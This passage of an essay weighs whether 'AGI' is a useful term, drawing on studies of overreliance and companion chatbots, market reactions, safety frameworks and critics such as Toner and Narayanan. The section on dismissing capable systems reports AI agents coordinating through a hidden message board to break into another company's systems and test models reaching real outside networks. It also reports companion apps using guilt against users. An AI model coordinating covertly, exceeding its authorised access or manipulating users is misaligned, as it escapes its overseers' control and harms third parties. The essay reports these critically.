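In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The formal proof has about 17 million lines, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it.

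A correct proof is still poor evidence for Musk's claim. Alpöge guided Claude towards a promising approach, although he wrote that it "far outpaced me" near the end. The proof shows extraordinary ability in only one field, which isn't enough for superintelligence.

Yann LeCun made a similar objection on 22 November. He pointed out there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person can, even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that companies have billions of hours of driving data, and that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. Some users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry passengers. The first reply is fair, because a teenager starts lessons with years of experience of roads and moving objects. The second doesn't answer LeCun, because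 a car can carry passengers in some places without being able to drive everywhere.

LeCun's example doesn't refute Musk's claim on its own, because a system could be far better than people at most mental tasks and still drive badly. But Musk would need evidence for it from most of those other tasks, and a mathematical proof can't provide that.

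## What depends on the distinction, and whether to keep the term

People can mistake a fluent chatbot for a general intelligence, or dismiss a broadly capable system as just a chatbot. Both mistakes can do harm, but in different ways, so each needs its own evidence.

### Taking a fluent chatbot for a general intelligence

The argument that this mistake does harm has four steps:

1. A system talks fluently and confidently, so people credit it with more ability than it has.
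2. People who credit it with more ability rely on its answers more.
3. Some of those answers are wrong, and the people relying on them can't tell which.
4. They therefore act on wrong answers, and some of them suffer for it.

Most of these steps have reasonable support. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that empathy and small talk can lead users to think a system is more competent. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer thousands of multiple-choice questions and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". Answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o worded as nearly certain were wrong 15% of the time across five languages, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about newer models. As an example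 of the harm, an expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites lawyers who used briefs with invented content in court, and thinks one such case could easily cost $10,000.

Whether belief leads to reliance is harder to establish. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested this with 410 American adults in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Participants answered questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. They also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100, giving it an average of 59 for capacities such as reasoning and memory and 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear.

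People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feelings to it took the advice slightly less often. People who thought it might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but there was strong evidence that they did not follow its advice more often. This counts against the common worry that someone who thinks a chatbot is sentient, as Lemoine did, will believe whatever it tells them. Colombatto and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for advice on relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem more relevant.

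The advice really came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the people who received it were on their own. These people switched in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and ended up no more accurate than before. They were no less willing to switch in the second half of the task.

The study doesn't show that believing in ChatGPT's intelligence caused people to follow it. Frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri also took more advice, so habit may explain some of the pattern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* expresses the same reservation about causes. It also describes "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and let it override their own judgment.

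People can be harmed by relying on a chatbot without believing that it is AGI. A lawyer who files citations it invented only has to believe that it can look up cases. The same harm could occur even if the chatbot were AGI, because a machine that matched an educated adult in every mental ability would still make mistakes. Knowing how often the system invents cases would protect the lawyer better than knowing whether it is AGI.

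### Attachment without a mistaken belief

A related concern is that people grow attached to companion chatbots because they think there is a mind behind the words, and that this attachment then harms them. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tested part of the first claim. They invited passers-by at places like community fairs and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a Replika character. Before the chat, some participants read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", and others read that it had no mind or emotion behind it.

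Describing Jackie as having a mind made people somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with Jackie, but no less sceptical that Jackie could inspire or improve them. Average ratings for both kinds of companionship were low, at 2.6 and 3.3 out of 7. Belief in a mind therefore seems to affect first impressions a little, but people spent only 15 minutes with Jackie, so the result may not apply to attachment.

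Attached users often know that they are talking to a machine, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo note. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), about a fifth of the posts by Character.AI users expressed emotional attachment, and one user wrote, "I know it's not real, but I kinda wish it was real!" Attachment doesn't increase with a model's ability either. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, users who missed GPT-4o called its successors "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

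Randomised trials give mixed evidence of harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, even though they found the model less engaging as the weeks passed. The conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health, so wanting more of them is a warning sign, though not yet an injury.

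In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on their social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with friends and family, but the study measured these effects by their distance from neutral, whether harmful or helpful. On its scale from 1 (harmful) to 7 (helpful), answers of 1 and 7 both count as 3 points. The finding therefore can't show that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people worse off.

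Some of the clearest grounds for concern come from product design. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as guilt. Correcting users' beliefs won't stop an app from doing this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 participants in which a basic notice that the system was an AI didn't even change how people saw it.

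### Dismissing a capable system as a chatbot

The opposite mistake leads to harm in a different way:

1. Someone who thinks of a system as a chatbot assumes that the worst it can do is give a bad answer.
2. They therefore connect it to email, files or the internet without tight limits or close monitoring.
3. The system can use those connections to do things that nobody authorised.
4. Some of those things do damage.

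The last two steps both happened in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's models had been following instructions that described the test environment as a simulation, but the environment had live internet access by mistake.

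These cases are poor evidence for the first two steps, however. The operators were AI developers who knew their models could do more than chat, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Nobody has shown that underestimating the models caused either breach. The cases do suggest that containment is difficult even for people who expect trouble. Anthropic took about five months to detect the earliest incident, and an office that thinks it has bought a chatbot would probably be slower.

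The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a useful distinction for thinking about such risks in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil. They separate *capability*, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from *power*, the ability to change the environment. A model that writes excellent emails has the same capability whether or not it can send them, but it has power over a company's correspondence only if it can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can limit AI systems' power however capable the systems become.

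The July breach is a problem for this view, because skill at breaking into computers is a capability that can be used to gain power, and the agents used it to get access to Hugging Face's systems. The distinction still helps ordinary customers, who need to know what a model can access as well as how well it performs. They can also make both mistakes at once, by trusting a model's answers too much and putting too few limits on what it can do.

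### What investors did

On Tuesday, 8 September, American markets opened for the first time since Jensen Huang's post about AGI, after a holiday weekend. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% that day, compared with a 0.3% fall after Huang's similar remark in March. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, and those in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%.

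The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the gains went to the companies most dependent on OpenAI, because Astra had put OpenAI back in the technical lead. On this reading, investors were responding to a better product and would have done so whatever it was called. But one day's prices are weak evidence, because Astra had been out since Thursday and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on the same Tuesday.

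Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks real interest rates (rates after inflation), not share prices, are the place to look for signs that investors expect AGI. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 now at a real rate of 2%, but only about $39 at 10%. The arrival of AGI could therefore make Nvidia's shares fall, even if its profits held up.

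Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021. Halperin attributes the rise partly to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to it. He also cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. Halperin takes this as a sign of disappointment. But yields also fall when frightened investors buy government bonds, so some of the drop could reflect worry about what the new models might do.

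Declaring AGI no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so it now has little direct financial effect. The promise of AGI may matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the value of AI companies may rest partly on that promise, which gives their leaders a strong reason to declare success eventually. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complains that the prospect of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in political debates about how AI affects society.

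### Rules that name an ability instead

Companies can apply their safety frameworks without deciding whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and similar policies at other companies name a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, and describe the level at which it would become a serious risk. The company then tests each new model and takes extra precautions if it reaches that level.

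This can give a very different result from a test for AGI. A program that could do nothing but break into well-defended networks would be narrow but would cross a cyber threshold. A machine that exactly matched an average adult at every mental task would be AGI by several definitions but probably wouldn't cross the threshold, because the average adult can't break into such networks. The threshold is more useful than the AGI test to someone who has to protect a hospital's computers.

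Officials can also act without deciding whether the agents are generally intelligent. According to The Next Web, fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about the July breach.

Thresholds only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. A list that covers hacking might leave out the ability of hundreds of agents to coordinate in secret. Generality matters to safety because the wider a system's range of abilities, the more likely it is that a dangerous one isn't on the list. A regulator could reasonably require broader tests and closer monitoring for such systems without deciding whether they are AGI, since the breadth of a system's abilities can be measured separately.

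### Two arguments for giving up on AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had gone off, and it had immediate effects on the war and on world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Because new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, they don't expect a sudden transformation to show that AGI has arrived.

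They then object to each way of defining it:

- A definition by effects on the world has the familiar weakness of economic definitions, that the result depends on society as well as the machine.
- A definition by humanlike inner workings is hard to test, because researchers can't easily observe those workings.
- A definition by benchmark scores encourages developers to raise the scores without making the system more useful.

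The essay concludes that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for what businesses or governments should do. The response to Huang's post is consistent with this. The essay's claim that the economic effects will take decades is much less certain, and AI can already do some of the things the essay said it couldn't. The essay also accepts that one development, AI that improves AI research without limit, might bring sudden change, and it calls for early warning of this. But it points out that AGI could arrive without this ability, or the ability without AGI, so a warning system should look for the ability itself.

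Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are concerned with what researchers should aim for. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
- *Supercharging bad science*: when the goal is vague, almost any result can seem to support it.
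- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers treat the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical, although it involves social and ethical judgments.
- *Goal lottery*: money, fashion or luck makes a goal popular without good reasons for it.
- *Generality debt*: developers rely on a system being "general" to postpone decisions about what it is for.
- *Normalized exclusion*: affected communities and other disciplines have no say in the goal.

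They recommend stating specific goals, pursuing many of them at once, and involving more people in choosing them. The dispute over Astra illustrates the first trap, since Brockman, Huang and Marcus used one word for different things. The evidence for some of the other traps is weaker. Researchers chased benchmark scores and ignored outside experts long before AGI was fashionable, so it is hard to tell how much the term contributes to these problems.

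Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out better definitions solving the problem. But they argue that people mostly want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to help. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is a more humane goal than AGI but no more specific.

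### Vague up close

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to critics of the term in June 2026. He argued that a destination that is clear from a distance becomes vague up close, but that this doesn't make it incoherent. A driver 200 miles away can follow the signs to London without knowing where the city begins. In the outer suburbs, the driver may wonder whether this is London yet, and the postal service and the local council may give different answers.

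Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from much the same observation in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* but reaches a different conclusion. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every machine was far from all of them, the word was useful for pointing in their general direction. The best systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so the word makes different listeners think of different things.

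Toner and Irving could both be right, since a coherent term can still be a poor guide once people are close to AGI. Irving's reply works best against the claim that AGI never meant anything. It is weaker if the definitions describe separate achievements that only looked like one from a distance. Toner gives a reason to think they do. If machines had improved evenly, they might have met all the definitions at around the same time, but their abilities are uneven, so years could pass between meeting one definition and the next. Learning a skill as quickly as a person is also a different achievement from doing most paid work, not just another way to define the same one.

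### Would specific terms do the same work?

Toner recommends that speakers name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a person. One can test this proposal by rewriting typical statements.

| Statement | Specific version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI will cause mass unemployment." | AI as adaptable as people will cause mass unemployment. | The reason for the prediction becomes visible |
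| "AGI will lead to an intelligence explosion." | AI that does all AI research without people will lead to one. | The prediction may now apply to a system that isn't AGI |
| "Astra is AGI." | Astra completed 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index acceptably. | Readers learn something they can check, but get no overall verdict |
| "We aim to build AGI." | We aim to build a system with these 50 abilities. | The aim of handling tasks that aren't on the list disappears |

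The first three rewrites are improvements. A LessWrong post about *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* adds that specific terms make it easier to find out that a theory is wrong. The last rewrite fails because a system with exactly 50 abilities that its developers had planned would be narrow by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, however impressive the abilities were.

The lab could instead say that it wants a system that can learn most tasks nobody prepared it for. That would restore the missing idea, but it is also a definition of AGI, and people would soon argue about which tasks the system must learn and how well. Dropping the abbreviation would therefore leave the idea of generality in use and some of the disputes unresolved. Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that definitions help people identify important concepts. The concept of generality still distinguishes a research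 aim from a list of products.

The term "AGI" does little harm as the name of a research field or a distant aim. In a contract, a law or a claim about a particular model, a writer can nearly always inform readers better by using something more exact. Switching to another broad label is less likely to help. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because it is still distant enough to be a useful direction, but Elon Musk has already announced that it has arrived.
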